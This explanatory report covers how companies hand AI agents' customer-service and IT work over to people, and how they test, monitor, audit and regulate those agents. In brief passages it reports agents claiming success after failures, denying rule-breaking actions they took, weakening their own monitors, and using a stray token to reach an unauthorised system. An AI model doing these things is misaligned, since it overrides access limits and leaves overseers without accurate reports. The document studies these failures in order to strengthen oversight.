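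After technical escalations, workers matched the quality of chats that people had handled from the start, but took longer. Chats escalated for emotion turned out worse. Wang and colleagues blame late takeovers, because the frustration alarm tended to go off late in the chat, when the customer was already angry. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after these escalations, compared with 10.0 after technical ones. Their messages also did less to ask questions and offer solutions, but showed about as much empathy, according to grades from a language model. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little chance of rescuing these chats and so made less effort.

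The evidence for reduced effort is modest, because the difference is only about one message per chat. Pay could also explain the difference. A worker earned the same for an angry customer as for an easy one, so a long attempt to put things right took time she could have spent on another paid chat.

The matching probably also exaggerates the damage in this group. It paired chats by characteristics such as the type of problem and the tone of the customer's first message. But the alarm picked out customers who became angry later, while many of their matches presumably stayed calm. A fairer comparison would use customers who became angry while a person was helping them. For chats without a takeover, the 0.858-point fall probably understates the damage, because these chats seemed to be going well.

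The comparisons also use few ratings, 446 for emotional escalations and 418 for supervisors' own takeovers, including those from the matched chats. The difference between falls of 0.928 and 0.524 points could therefore be chance. Repeat contacts are better evidence for stepping in early, because the difference of 9.2 percentage points between the two groups is unlikely to be chance alone. Even so, supervisors may have chosen chats that were easier to save.

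An earlier alert might help, but software has trouble recognising frustration. In NatWest's tests, an automated grader running on GPT-4.1 agreed with the bank's experts on 79% to 92% of yes-or-no judgements about matters such as factual accuracy, but on only about 60% of those about frustration and empathy. A newer model may do better.

The Taobao agent dates from 2024, and a current agent would probably need fewer takeovers. There is little newer evidence on what happens after a takeover. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Zhang and Narayandas, published in 2026, which found that AI assistance in online chats worked poorly when the company had to recover from an earlier service failure. This fits the Taobao result, but the AI in Zhang and Narayandas's experiment assisted employees and didn't run the chats itself. NatWest's results come from simulated customers and staff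 testers, so they don't show how real customers fare after a handover.

### What a good handover carries

An employee who takes over needs to know what the customer wants, what the agent has already done and why it stopped. TechTarget also recommends suggested next steps and any warnings about risk or company policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds the original request word for word, failed attempts, and a saved copy of the agent's progress so the agent can resume later. It also says to label the agent's proposed next step as a suggestion, so nobody mistakes it for a decision.

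The table shows what this could look like for a refund that failed and for the memory leak in the checkout service.

| | Headphone refund | Checkout fault |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | "They arrived broken and I want my money back" | Memory alert at 3:30 a.m. |
| What the agent found | $60 order, delivered 12 days ago | Memory climbs only on servers with the new version |
| What it did | Sent one refund request, which returned an error | Restarted two servers and raised the memory limit on one |
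| Why it stopped | A second request might pay her twice | Memory is climbing again |
| What is still open | She expects an answer today | The higher memory limit is still in place |
| Suggested next step | Check the payment record before trying again | Return to the previous version |

Agents sometimes report success after an action has failed, so the handover should include the payment system's reply as well as the agent's summary.

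The case also needs a new owner. Under CHAP's procedure for the end of a shift, the next person has to accept the work before the software reassigns it. Without a step like this, an agent could close its side of the case while the case sits in a queue nobody is watching.

### How an IT escalation differs

An on-call engineer may take over a system that the agent has already changed. In the checkout example, restarting the servers cleared the memory that might have shown what was leaking. The higher memory limit delays the next alert, which could make the fault look less serious than it is. The engineer needs a list of every change, including when it was made and how to undo it, to distinguish the original fault from the effects of the agent's changes.

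The agent also has to stop making changes. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), escalation suspends the agent until someone with more authority responds. Otherwise the engineer might roll back the release while the agent is still restarting servers, and then couldn't tell which action had worked.

Suspending the agent lets the leak continue while the engineer wakes up. A customer waiting for a refund may lose patience, but a checkout service that has run out of memory loses orders every minute. A company can prepare by setting up an alert to a second engineer after five minutes, for example, or by approving one safe emergency step in advance, such as sending orders only to servers with the old version.

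If the agent resumes, its saved progress may be out of date because the engineer may have changed settings that its plan relied on. It should read the system's current state before it acts.

### Supervisors and the loss of skill

A company can assign some employees only to supervise agents, or have everyone both supervise agents and handle ordinary cases. Wang and colleagues argue that specialised supervisors may notice customers' frustration earlier and step in sooner. But they would deal mainly with angry customers, which is tiring, and might forget how to handle ordinary problems. Mixed roles keep employees in practice and may improve the other chats, as at Taobao, but a worker busy with her own customer may notice trouble too late.

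Wang and colleagues tested only mixed roles and didn't measure skill loss. A direct test would randomly assign some employees to supervision alone and, after several months, compare how well both groups handled ordinary cases.

New employees may have fewer chances to learn, because agents now take the easy cases they usually learn on. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, IBM found that hiring fewer beginners left it short of experienced staff several years later. On-call engineers could also lose practice if an agent diagnosed every routine fault.

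Gartner found that 85% of customer service leaders were adding tasks to frontline jobs, according to destinationCRM's *Service and Support Leaders Expand Human Agent Responsibilities*. It also found that 63% were shrinking their frontline staff by not replacing people who left, and 31% had made layoffs because of AI or planned to by early 2027.

### Companies that cut staff and changed course

A company can easily overestimate how many employees an agent will replace. In a hypothetical example, a service team handles 650 easy cases a month at 5 minutes each and 350 hard ones at 15 minutes each. If an agent takes all the easy cases, employees handle 65% fewer cases, but their working time falls by only 38%, from 8,500 minutes to 5,250. Takeovers and repeat contacts would reduce the saving further.

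Cuts to the number of human agents have so far been limited. In a Gartner survey of 275 service leaders, 21% said their organisations had reduced the number of human agents because of AI, by 16.7% on average (Gibson, 2026, *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*). If the organisations surveyed were of similar size, that would be about 3.5% of their human agents. Only 4% of customer service organisations had achieved the return they expected from AI (Gibson, 2026, *AI ROI falls short for customer service*).

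Some employers have already reversed job cuts they made because of AI. *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 American hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half. In it, 32% worked for organisations that had cut a role or let someone go mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for the same role. Of those, 40% said AI couldn't replace employees' knowledge of the organisation, and 38% said the work needed more human oversight than expected. The survey covered all kinds of jobs, so it doesn't show how common reversals are in customer service. Gartner (2026) predicted in February that half of the companies that blamed AI for job cuts would rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles.

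The best-known reversal, at the Swedish payments company Klarna, was only partial. In 2024, Klarna introduced an AI assistant that handled 2.3 million customer requests in its first month, about two thirds of the total, according to Vedomosti's *ИИ-бумеранг* (2026). The company said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees. Klarna began hiring customer service staff again in 2025, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. But Klarna said its trial of human support was "not a step back from automation", according to Mousico's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*.

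Later figures support Klarna's description. The company restored some human service while continuing to shrink. By November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 employees and had saved $60 million (Observer, *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report*, 2025). In February 2026, Klarna reported that its total headcount had fallen by 49% since 2022. Siemiatkowski expects it to fall further, from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, mostly because the company won't replace people who leave (Entrepreneur, *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*). He also said that a growing share of the remaining staff would support customers (Mukherjee, *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue*, 2026).

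The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a smaller cut. In July 2025, it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot would answer calls. Employees and their union said calls were increasing, and in August the bank admitted its assessment had been wrong and let the affected employees choose whether to stay or leave. IBTimes Australia's *Commonwealth Bank Axes 119 More Jobs in Fresh Round of Cuts* (2026) attributes the reversal to opposition and to evidence that call volumes hadn't fallen as expected.

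The bank has since automated more of its customer service. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* says that by May 2026 the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* (2026) quotes a bank manager's figure that about 84.6% of self-service messages that month were resolved without leaving the messaging channel. The two figures may not measure the same thing. The bank's system sends sensitive conversations to specialists, along with summaries and suggested replies.

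In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that hundreds of people who answered the bank's online chats had lost their jobs as AI took over more of the work, according to Information Age. The 45 jobs that the bank restored were in Australia, but these people worked for Nutun, a contractor based in Johannesburg, so a count of the bank's own employees would miss the later cuts. In May, the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, had written that smaller teams would do some work and that "pretending otherwise does not protect workers", according to The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*.

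Ingka, the largest operator of IKEA stores, had a chatbot handling about 47% of enquiries by 2023, and it retrained roughly 8,500 call centre employees as interior design consultants, according to PYMNTS's *IKEA Turned 8,500 Call Agents Into Design Consultants* (2026). This kept people employed, but consultants who now only plan kitchens get no practice at taking over a failed refund, just as if they had left the company.

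## Testing, monitoring and audit records

An agent can close a case wrongly without triggering an escalation. If the customer doesn't object, the company will learn of the mistake only by looking for it. To find such mistakes, the company can test the agent before release in a setting where they do no harm, then monitor live cases and keep records of what the agent did.

### From simulated cases to full service

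A cautious company releases a new agent, or a new version of an old one, in stages.

| Stage | Whom a mistake can harm | What the stage can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases | Nobody | How real customers and live systems behave |
| Silent running, in which the agent drafts answers to real cases that a person or the older version handles | Nobody | How customers would react to the agent's own answers |
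| A small share of live cases | A few customers | Most rare errors |
| Wider release, by region or type of request | More customers at each step | Whether the new version beats the old one, once nobody uses the old one |

During silent running, the software has to block any tool call that would change a record. Otherwise an employee and the agent might both issue a refund for the same headphones.

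*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb went through the later stages when it replaced its customer support assistant. Airbnb first ran real requests through both versions but sent customers only the old version's replies. It had set its release conditions in advance, including that at least 90% of replies had to be correct and no more than 1% could be bad. One development version passed the accuracy checks but failed a separate risk check, so Airbnb didn't release it more widely.

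Airbnb then gave the new version to 1,346 customers and compared them with 1,328 who kept the old one. The share of replies that offered to connect the customer to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The share of customers passed to a person barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%, which suggests that the new version had not made staff harder to reach. More customers seemed to solve their problems without a person's help, though at this stage the difference could have been due to chance. Airbnb went on to expand the new version by region and language, and kept the old system ready in case it had to switch back.

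Before releasing a new version, a company should decide what would make it return to the old one. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests sending 5–10% of traffic to the new version, watching it for 24 to 48 hours, and returning to the old version if test scores or customer satisfaction fall. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that someone must have explicit authority to stop the release.

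Two days may be too short, because a customer whose refund never arrives might not write again for a week. There may also be too few cases. A shop with 100,000 cases a month handles about 6,667 in two days, and 5% of those is about 333. If the new version makes a serious error once in 1,000 cases, there is a 72% chance that none of the 333 contains one.

Going back to the old version doesn't recover refunds the new one has already paid. For agents that change records, *Evidence-Governed Adoption* therefore suggests that silent running, or approval of each action, may be safer than a small live release. In IT operations, giving the agent a small percentage of incidents is also a poor way to limit harm, because even 5% could include the worst outage of the year. Starting with services that few customers depend on makes more sense.

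### Nubank's simulated customers

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million customers, has compared simulated results with live ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the bank's agent for customers whose cards haven't arrived. A simulator called Snowglobe played the customers and made up the results of the agent's tool calls, so the tests changed no real accounts. It kept those results consistent within a conversation, so if the agent looked up the same card twice, the card's status stayed the same unless something had happened in between.

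The researchers compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of the agent that Nubank had already used. A language model graded every conversation on five criteria, such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data. The table gives the average failure rate.

| Version | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% |
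| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% |

The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but reversed the middle two. It also made version 2 look much worse than it was. A simpler simulator, built from two ordinary language models, ranked the best version last.

The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.74, which Alcobaça and colleagues call high. With only four versions, though, unrelated scores would show a correlation at least that high about one time in eight. Both sets also depend on the same automated grader, so its mistakes could make them look more alike than they are. The simulated customers typically wrote 111 words in a conversation, compared with 19 for real customers.

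Nubank then used the simulator to develop a redesigned agent that handles a wider range of card requests. In simulation, three of the four revisions transferred more customers to a person unnecessarily than the starting version. The last revision reduced the rate of unnecessary transfers from 22.4% to 16.0%. In a live test, the redesigned agent's net promoter score (the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not) was 36.69 points higher than the old agent's.

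In a later live test, Nubank replaced the agent's language model with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In simulations, the new model had failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the old model, so the team revised the instructions before customers used it. In the live test, the self-service rate rose by 8.82 percentage points, and the net promoter score showed no statistically significant change.

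The live tests are good evidence that both changes improved what Nubank measured. They are weaker evidence that simulation helped, because no second team developed an agent without it. Nubank spent 4.4 days on each version of the redesigned agent, compared with 21.2 for the old one, but the team had also gained experience by then.

The self-service rate is the share of sessions in which the customer completed the case without asking for a person. A customer who quietly accepts a wrong delivery date could count as a success, as could happen with a containment rate. Two of the study's 16 authors work for Guardrails AI, which sells Snowglobe, and the rest work for Nubank.

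Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that made-up tool results leave the bank's own software untested. A simulation can't show, for example, whether a real payment system would reject a second request for the same refund.

### Monitoring live cases

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards agency NIST, explains that testing before release isn't enough because controlled tests leave out much of what happens in real use, and a model can respond differently to the same input. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and finds no trusted standard for monitoring. One workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

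For refunds and repairs, some useful signals are easy to name.

| Signal | Customer service | IT operations | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat contacts | The customer writes again about the same refund | The same alert returns | Customers who give up, and faults that take weeks to return |
| Reversals | An employee corrects a refund | An engineer undoes a change | Mistakes that nobody notices |
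| Complaints | The customer objects to a refusal | Another team reports slow service | Customers who received too much |
| Unusual tool use | Refunds per 100 cases double after an update | The agent reads a system it has never used before | Wrong actions that look routine |

A company needs to watch several of these measures at once because it can improve one at the expense of another. In an earlier Nubank study, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's satisfaction score rises if it passes difficult cases and frustrated customers to employees. Its self-service rate would normally fall at the same time, which would show that it was handing off more cases.

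Many companies also have a second language model grade the transcripts. This is the only practical way to read all of them, but the grader also makes mistakes. Gupta and colleagues compared four of Nubank's graders with the majority view of three analysts. After the team refined the graders' instructions, the graders agreed with the analysts in 73% to 89% of cases. Before that, the grader that checked whether the agent had verified customers' input agreed with them 69% of the time, less than the 78% it would have scored by giving every conversation the more common grade.

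Some graders raise far too many false alarms. In *PROBE* (2026), a language model flagged 159 of 207 possible rule violations, while people found only 42. The model caught 38 of those, so about three quarters of its alarms were false. An employee reviewing them would soon start ignoring them.

A monitoring system can also miss nearly all defects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes food and drink orders, using test conversations for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated check that decides whether a version can be released flagged none, while people found 23 defects. In one test conversation, the customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To respond safely, the agent needed to compare the allergy with the cart's contents. The grader had no category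 for safety and filed the problem under "brand voice".

The language model had detected many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it noted suspected bugs in 125. None of these notes stopped a release, because the final check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules and never read the grader's scores. The failure Zhang and colleagues describe therefore came more from a badly connected monitoring system than from a model that can't recognise mistakes. A company can test for this by planting a known error in a transcript and checking that an alarm reaches someone who can act on it.

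People should also read some of the transcripts that the grader passed, because if they read only the ones it flagged, they will find its false alarms but not the errors it missed.

### What a random sample can show

If employees review 300 randomly chosen cases and find no serious errors, the company can say with 95% confidence that the agent makes serious errors in less than about 1% of all cases. At a rate of 1%, the chance of drawing 300 cases without a serious error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 serious errors in 100,000 cases.

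For any large sample with no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases reviewed.

| Cases reviewed, no serious errors found | Highest likely error rate | Errors this allows in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Reviewing 30,000 cases at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, but small samples prove very little. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people checked 25 apparent false alarms by a language-model grader and found none that was clearly false. With a sample that small, the true rate of clear false alarms among such cases could still be as high as about 12%.

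The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only half, the limit for 300 cases doubles to 2%. The calculation also assumes that the agent stays the same, so the count starts again whenever its model or instructions change.

Reviewers need to look for rare and costly errors in cases with warning signs, because a random sample will usually miss them. Suppose 100,000 cases contain 100 serious errors, and 80 of those errors are in 2,000 cases with a warning sign, such as a refund that followed a failed tool call. A random sample of 300 from all the cases would contain 0.3 serious errors on average, and most such samples would contain none. A random sample of 300 from the 2,000 cases with a warning sign would contain 12 on average.

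Targeted review finds only the kinds of error someone thought to look for, and it can't give the overall error rate. The company still needs a smaller random sample to find what its warning signs miss. Software can check every case for some errors. For instance, it can compare each message that promises a refund with the payment record, so employees only have to read the cases where the two disagree.

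Most of Airbnb's sensitive safety categories make up well under 0.1% of messages, too few for Zhao and colleagues to estimate how often the assistant wrongly fails to pass such a case to a person. Separate software checks for these topics and sends those conversations straight to a person, regardless of the assistant's output. Staff also follow up on flagged conversations afterwards, in case the software acted too late.

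### What an audit log should contain

When a customer disputes a refund months later, the company needs to reconstruct what the agent saw and did. An audit log for the headphone case might look like this.

| What to record | In the headphone case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer's messages and the order record | What the agent knew |
| Versions | The model, instructions and tools in use that day | Which other cases may have the same fault |
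| Rules retrieved | The 30-day refund rule and its date | Whether the agent used an old policy |
| Tool calls and results | A $60 refund request and the payment system's confirmation | What changed |
| Identity used | The agent's account, with a $100 limit | Whose permissions allowed it |
| Approver | None for this refund; the service manager set the limit | Who authorised it |
| Outcome | The payment settled and the customer didn't write again | Whether it worked |

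*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar minimum, and adds permission checks, alerts and any point where a person took over. The versions are easy to leave out because nobody needs them when the case is handled. But if a company later finds that one version of its instructions led to wrong refunds, it can trace the other affected customers only if the log shows which cases used that version.

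In IT operations, the log also has to show which changes the agent made. AWS attributes its agent's actions to the agent in CloudTrail, the AWS log of activity in a customer's account.

The software around the agent should write the log and store it where the agent can't alter it. OpenAI has found agents weakening the systems that monitored them. Even a protected log can miss requests. If an agent finds a stray token and contacts another system directly, as one did at PocketOS, the request may appear only in that system's records, so investigators need those records as well as the agent's log.

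Logs also contain a lot of personal information. Nubank masks sensitive details, restricts access and limits how long it keeps the records. But too much masking can destroy evidence. If the log hides the account that received a refund, nobody can see that the money went to the wrong customer. Replacing the account number with a code that always stands for the same account avoids this.

### What a log can prove

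The headphone log can prove that the agent's account requested a $60 refund and that the payment system accepted it, but not that the headphones were broken. If the refund had needed approval, the log would show that somebody clicked a button, but not whether they had read the request. Rerunning the case with the same inputs adds little evidence, because the model may produce a different decision.

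An agent's messages are weaker evidence of what it did than its recorded actions. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents on banking rules and examined 287 cases in which an agent had broken a rule. Two language models graded the conversations and agreed that in 26.1% of these cases, the agent's message denied the action it had taken. In a typical case, a customer asked to withdraw from a credit agreement after the deadline. The agent processed the withdrawal, then told the customer that the deadline had passed. Anyone who read only the conversation would have concluded that the agent had followed the rule.

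Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and like those messages to customers, it may not match the action. A payment record comes from separate software, so what the model writes doesn't change it. The reasoning is still worth keeping because it may help an engineer find a confusing rule, which the engineer can then change and test.

### A proposal for outside assurance

Tests and logs are hard for an outsider to judge when every company describes its agents differently. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each agent that a bank uses. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator. He and two of his five co-authors work with MLCommons, a non-profit that would sponsor the profiles. Another co-author works at Zendesk, which sells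 customer service agents. The draft's 52 suggested uses include customer chat, payment disputes and IT incident response.

Each profile states how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it, all specifically enough that a test could prove the profile false. For the headphone shop, the profile might state that the agent reliably handles refunds for damaged goods without approval, that it can't pay more than $100 or change a customer's bank details, and that the payment system enforces both limits. A single successful $600 refund would disprove this. An agent that fails a minimum safety condition gets no profile, however good its average results.

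The evidence behind a profile can have one of three levels.

| Level | Who produces the evidence | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | The company | It compiles documents and settings; nothing runs |
| 2, validated | The company | It tests the agent in its own systems |
| 3, verified | An independent assessor | The assessor runs those tests |

If the evidence for one part of the claim is only at Level 1, the whole profile counts as Level 1. A separate label marks agents that an assessor has also tested in a shared environment, so banks can compare results.

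The most useful idea in the draft by Hsu and colleagues is to check human approval by examining how long reviewers take and how often they change or reject a proposal. They would not accept a setting that requires approval as proof that a person controls the agent. If the records show that people approve everything by reflex, the profile has to describe the agent as more independent than its settings suggest.

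Hsu and colleagues expect the first two levels to be inexpensive, independent verification (Level 3) to cost more, and the shared tests to cost the most. Frequent renewal could add a lot to these costs. The profiles in their two worked examples last a month at most, and a significant change to the model or its tools ends them sooner. On those terms, a bank that wanted continuous Level 3 coverage would need an outside assessor at least twelve times a year for every agent.

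Large banks may also have too many agents to assess one by one. At BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on a shared internal platform. Hsu and colleagues suggest a profile for the platform itself, which would set a limit on what any agent built there can do. This would save work, but a mistake in the platform's profile would undermine the profile of every agent that relies on it.

The draft doesn't settle who would qualify as an independent assessor, or how many times an assessor should repeat a test when an agent's behaviour varies. The profiles don't fully cover fairness, consumer protection or cybersecurity, so an agent could have a Level 3 profile and still treat some customers unfairly. Hsu and colleagues also say it is an open question which of the profile's measures best predict real incidents. Answering it would require banks to share their incident records as well as their profiles.

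## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

A log can show what an agent did, but who pays for the damage depends on a contract or a court ruling. The best-known ruling so far is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerned a refund of a few hundred dollars. It came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid full price and applied for the reduction within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline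 still didn't pay the difference.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the argument remarkable, saying it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) attributes the "separate legal entity" wording to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase.

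He decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a customer |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The airline's own web page contradicted it |
| Air Canada was careless | It hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
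| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Customers needn't check one part of a website against another |
| Relying on it caused a loss | Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision contains two arithmetic errors of C$10 each. Based on the tribunal's own fare figures, the damages should have been C$670.88.

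The ruling carries little weight as a precedent. A lawyer quoted by Out-Law News said that it affects only the case itself. Air Canada also offered a thin defence. It relied on contract terms that it never produced, and it gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, so a company with records of careful testing might have had a stronger defence.

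### A stricter ruling in Germany

In May 2026, a ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm made that answer harder to defend. A consumer association had sued Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments, over answers from its website's chatbot. When asked whether the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot wrongly said yes. It also gave them two other specialist titles that don't exist.

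Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it, and that its source material contained no false statements about the doctors. The court treated the answers as the company's own commercial conduct because Aesthetify had put the chatbot into operation and had enough influence over it. Aesthetify had shown this influence after the complaint by having the chatbot reprogrammed with a new instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The company was also responsible for its contractor.

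Because the conduct was the company's own, the court didn't need to find that Aesthetify had been careless. It added that it would have found the company careless anyway, since patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications. The court left open whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question, which could matter if a customer manipulates an agent into promising a refund.

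The court issued an injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and awarded the association €260 for its costs. It allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the two cases may show a trend towards strict liability for what chatbots say on companies' own websites. Strict liability fits the Hamm ruling better than *Moffatt*, which rests on a lack of reasonable care. The paper also describes the doctors as liable, but the judgment is against their company. DLA Piper found no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026.

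Another German court has held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*. Like Rivers, the judges didn't expect users to check everything for themselves. Google said the ruling wasn't yet final.

### When an agent acts

These cases all concern what software told people, and none settles who bears the loss when an agent cancels the wrong order or deletes a database.

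The Hamm court's reasoning could extend to an agent's actions. The court relied on an earlier Federal Court of Justice decision about a program that assembled contracts from users' answers. The company behind the program was responsible for each contract, even though no employee had decided what went into it. A refund issued by an agent is similar, because the company chose to let software make the payment. But a contract generator assembles text that people wrote beforehand, while an agent may do something nobody planned. The Hamm court considered this difference for a chatbot's answers and found that it didn't matter. Another court might disagree if an agent had found a stray password and used it on a system it was never meant to reach.

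Schneier on Security proposes that the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, much as it treats a person who signs contracts in a company's name.

California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper notes that defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the fault, so a company can still blame its supplier.

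### What the EU AI Act requires of a service agent

The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't settle who pays for a mistake. The duty that applies to most customer service agents is in Article 50, which has applied since August 2, 2026, and requires systems that interact directly with people to inform them that they are dealing with AI.

The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that sells the agent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also count a company as a provider if it builds its own chatbot and runs it under its own name. The guidelines aren't binding, but they specify what counts as disclosure. A greeting such as "You are interacting with an AI system" is enough if people can see it clearly before or during the first exchange. A notice in the terms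 and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the software an "assistant".

An agent also has to disclose on whose behalf it is acting. Cursor's support bot signed its emails "Sam" before the duty applied. Today a provider would have to design such a bot so that an EU customer could tell the email came from AI, for example with a label at the top.

The law makes an exception when a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The guidelines also exclude tools that only help an employee write to customers. If an employee properly reviews a draft and sends it, the customer is dealing with a person. But a company can't avoid the duty just because an employee could have reviewed the messages.

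The guidelines partly cover IT agents. An agent should identify itself as AI when it asks an engineer to approve a server restart, but not when it restarts the server through another program, because then it has nobody to inform.

### High-risk uses and the new dates

The AI Act's rules on human oversight and logs cover far fewer agents, because they apply only to uses that the law classes as high-risk. These include credit scoring and insurance pricing, as Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains, but not refunds or address changes.

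Using an agent to assess a bank customer's finances and decide on her request for a higher credit card limit is high-risk. Skadden describes an exception for systems that don't materially influence a decision, which might cover an agent that only collects her payslips for an employee. It wouldn't cover an agent that scores her finances. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list of high-risk uses, and assessing someone's economic situation is a form of profiling.

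Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), using biometrics to verify the claimed identity of callers to a bank's customer service falls outside the high-risk category for biometrics.

For a high-risk use, Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article sets a minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch. A bank could appoint trained reviewers and still have a catch rate as low as the one Anthropic measured.

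In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Oversight and logs for listed uses, such as credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
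| Oversight and logs for AI in regulated products, such as lifts | August 2, 2028 |

AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the postponement doesn't cover the duty to identify a chatbot as AI.

A private company's credit agent already in service when the rules start will be exempt until its design changes significantly. Companies often replace their agents' models and instructions, so they will have to decide which changes are significant. A bank that keeps an old agent to avoid the new duties would also miss any improvements in newer ones.

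### Consumer law and the right to reach a person

The high-risk rules don't cover an agent that issues refunds, but ordinary consumer law applies to it in full. Countries differ more on whether a customer has the right to deal with a person.

| | Status | Must the company disclose the AI? | Can the customer demand a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Law | Yes, unless it is obvious | No |
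| UK regulator on AI agents | Guidance on existing law | If it might affect the customer's decisions | The guidance gives no such right |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | Law | Yes, under the EU AI Act | Yes |
| US Keep Call Centers in America bill | Proposal | Yes, at the start | Yes, one in the United States |

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that companies are as responsible for an agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another firm supplied the agent. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't binding. However, a company that breaks the laws behind it can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

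British law generally gives a customer 30 days to reject faulty goods for a full refund. If an agent refused the customer with the broken headphones on day 12 because it had found an old 10-day limit, it would be denying her a legal right as well as misreading the shop's policy. In one of its examples, which concerns refunds, the Competition and Markets Authority advises companies to correct an agent's instructions quickly if the agent overlooks a returns policy.

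The authority also asks for "a human in the loop", but it seems to mean something less strict than having a person approve each action. In its refund example, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the agent's exchanges with customers. A shop could do that by checking a sample of closed cases after the refunds have been paid.

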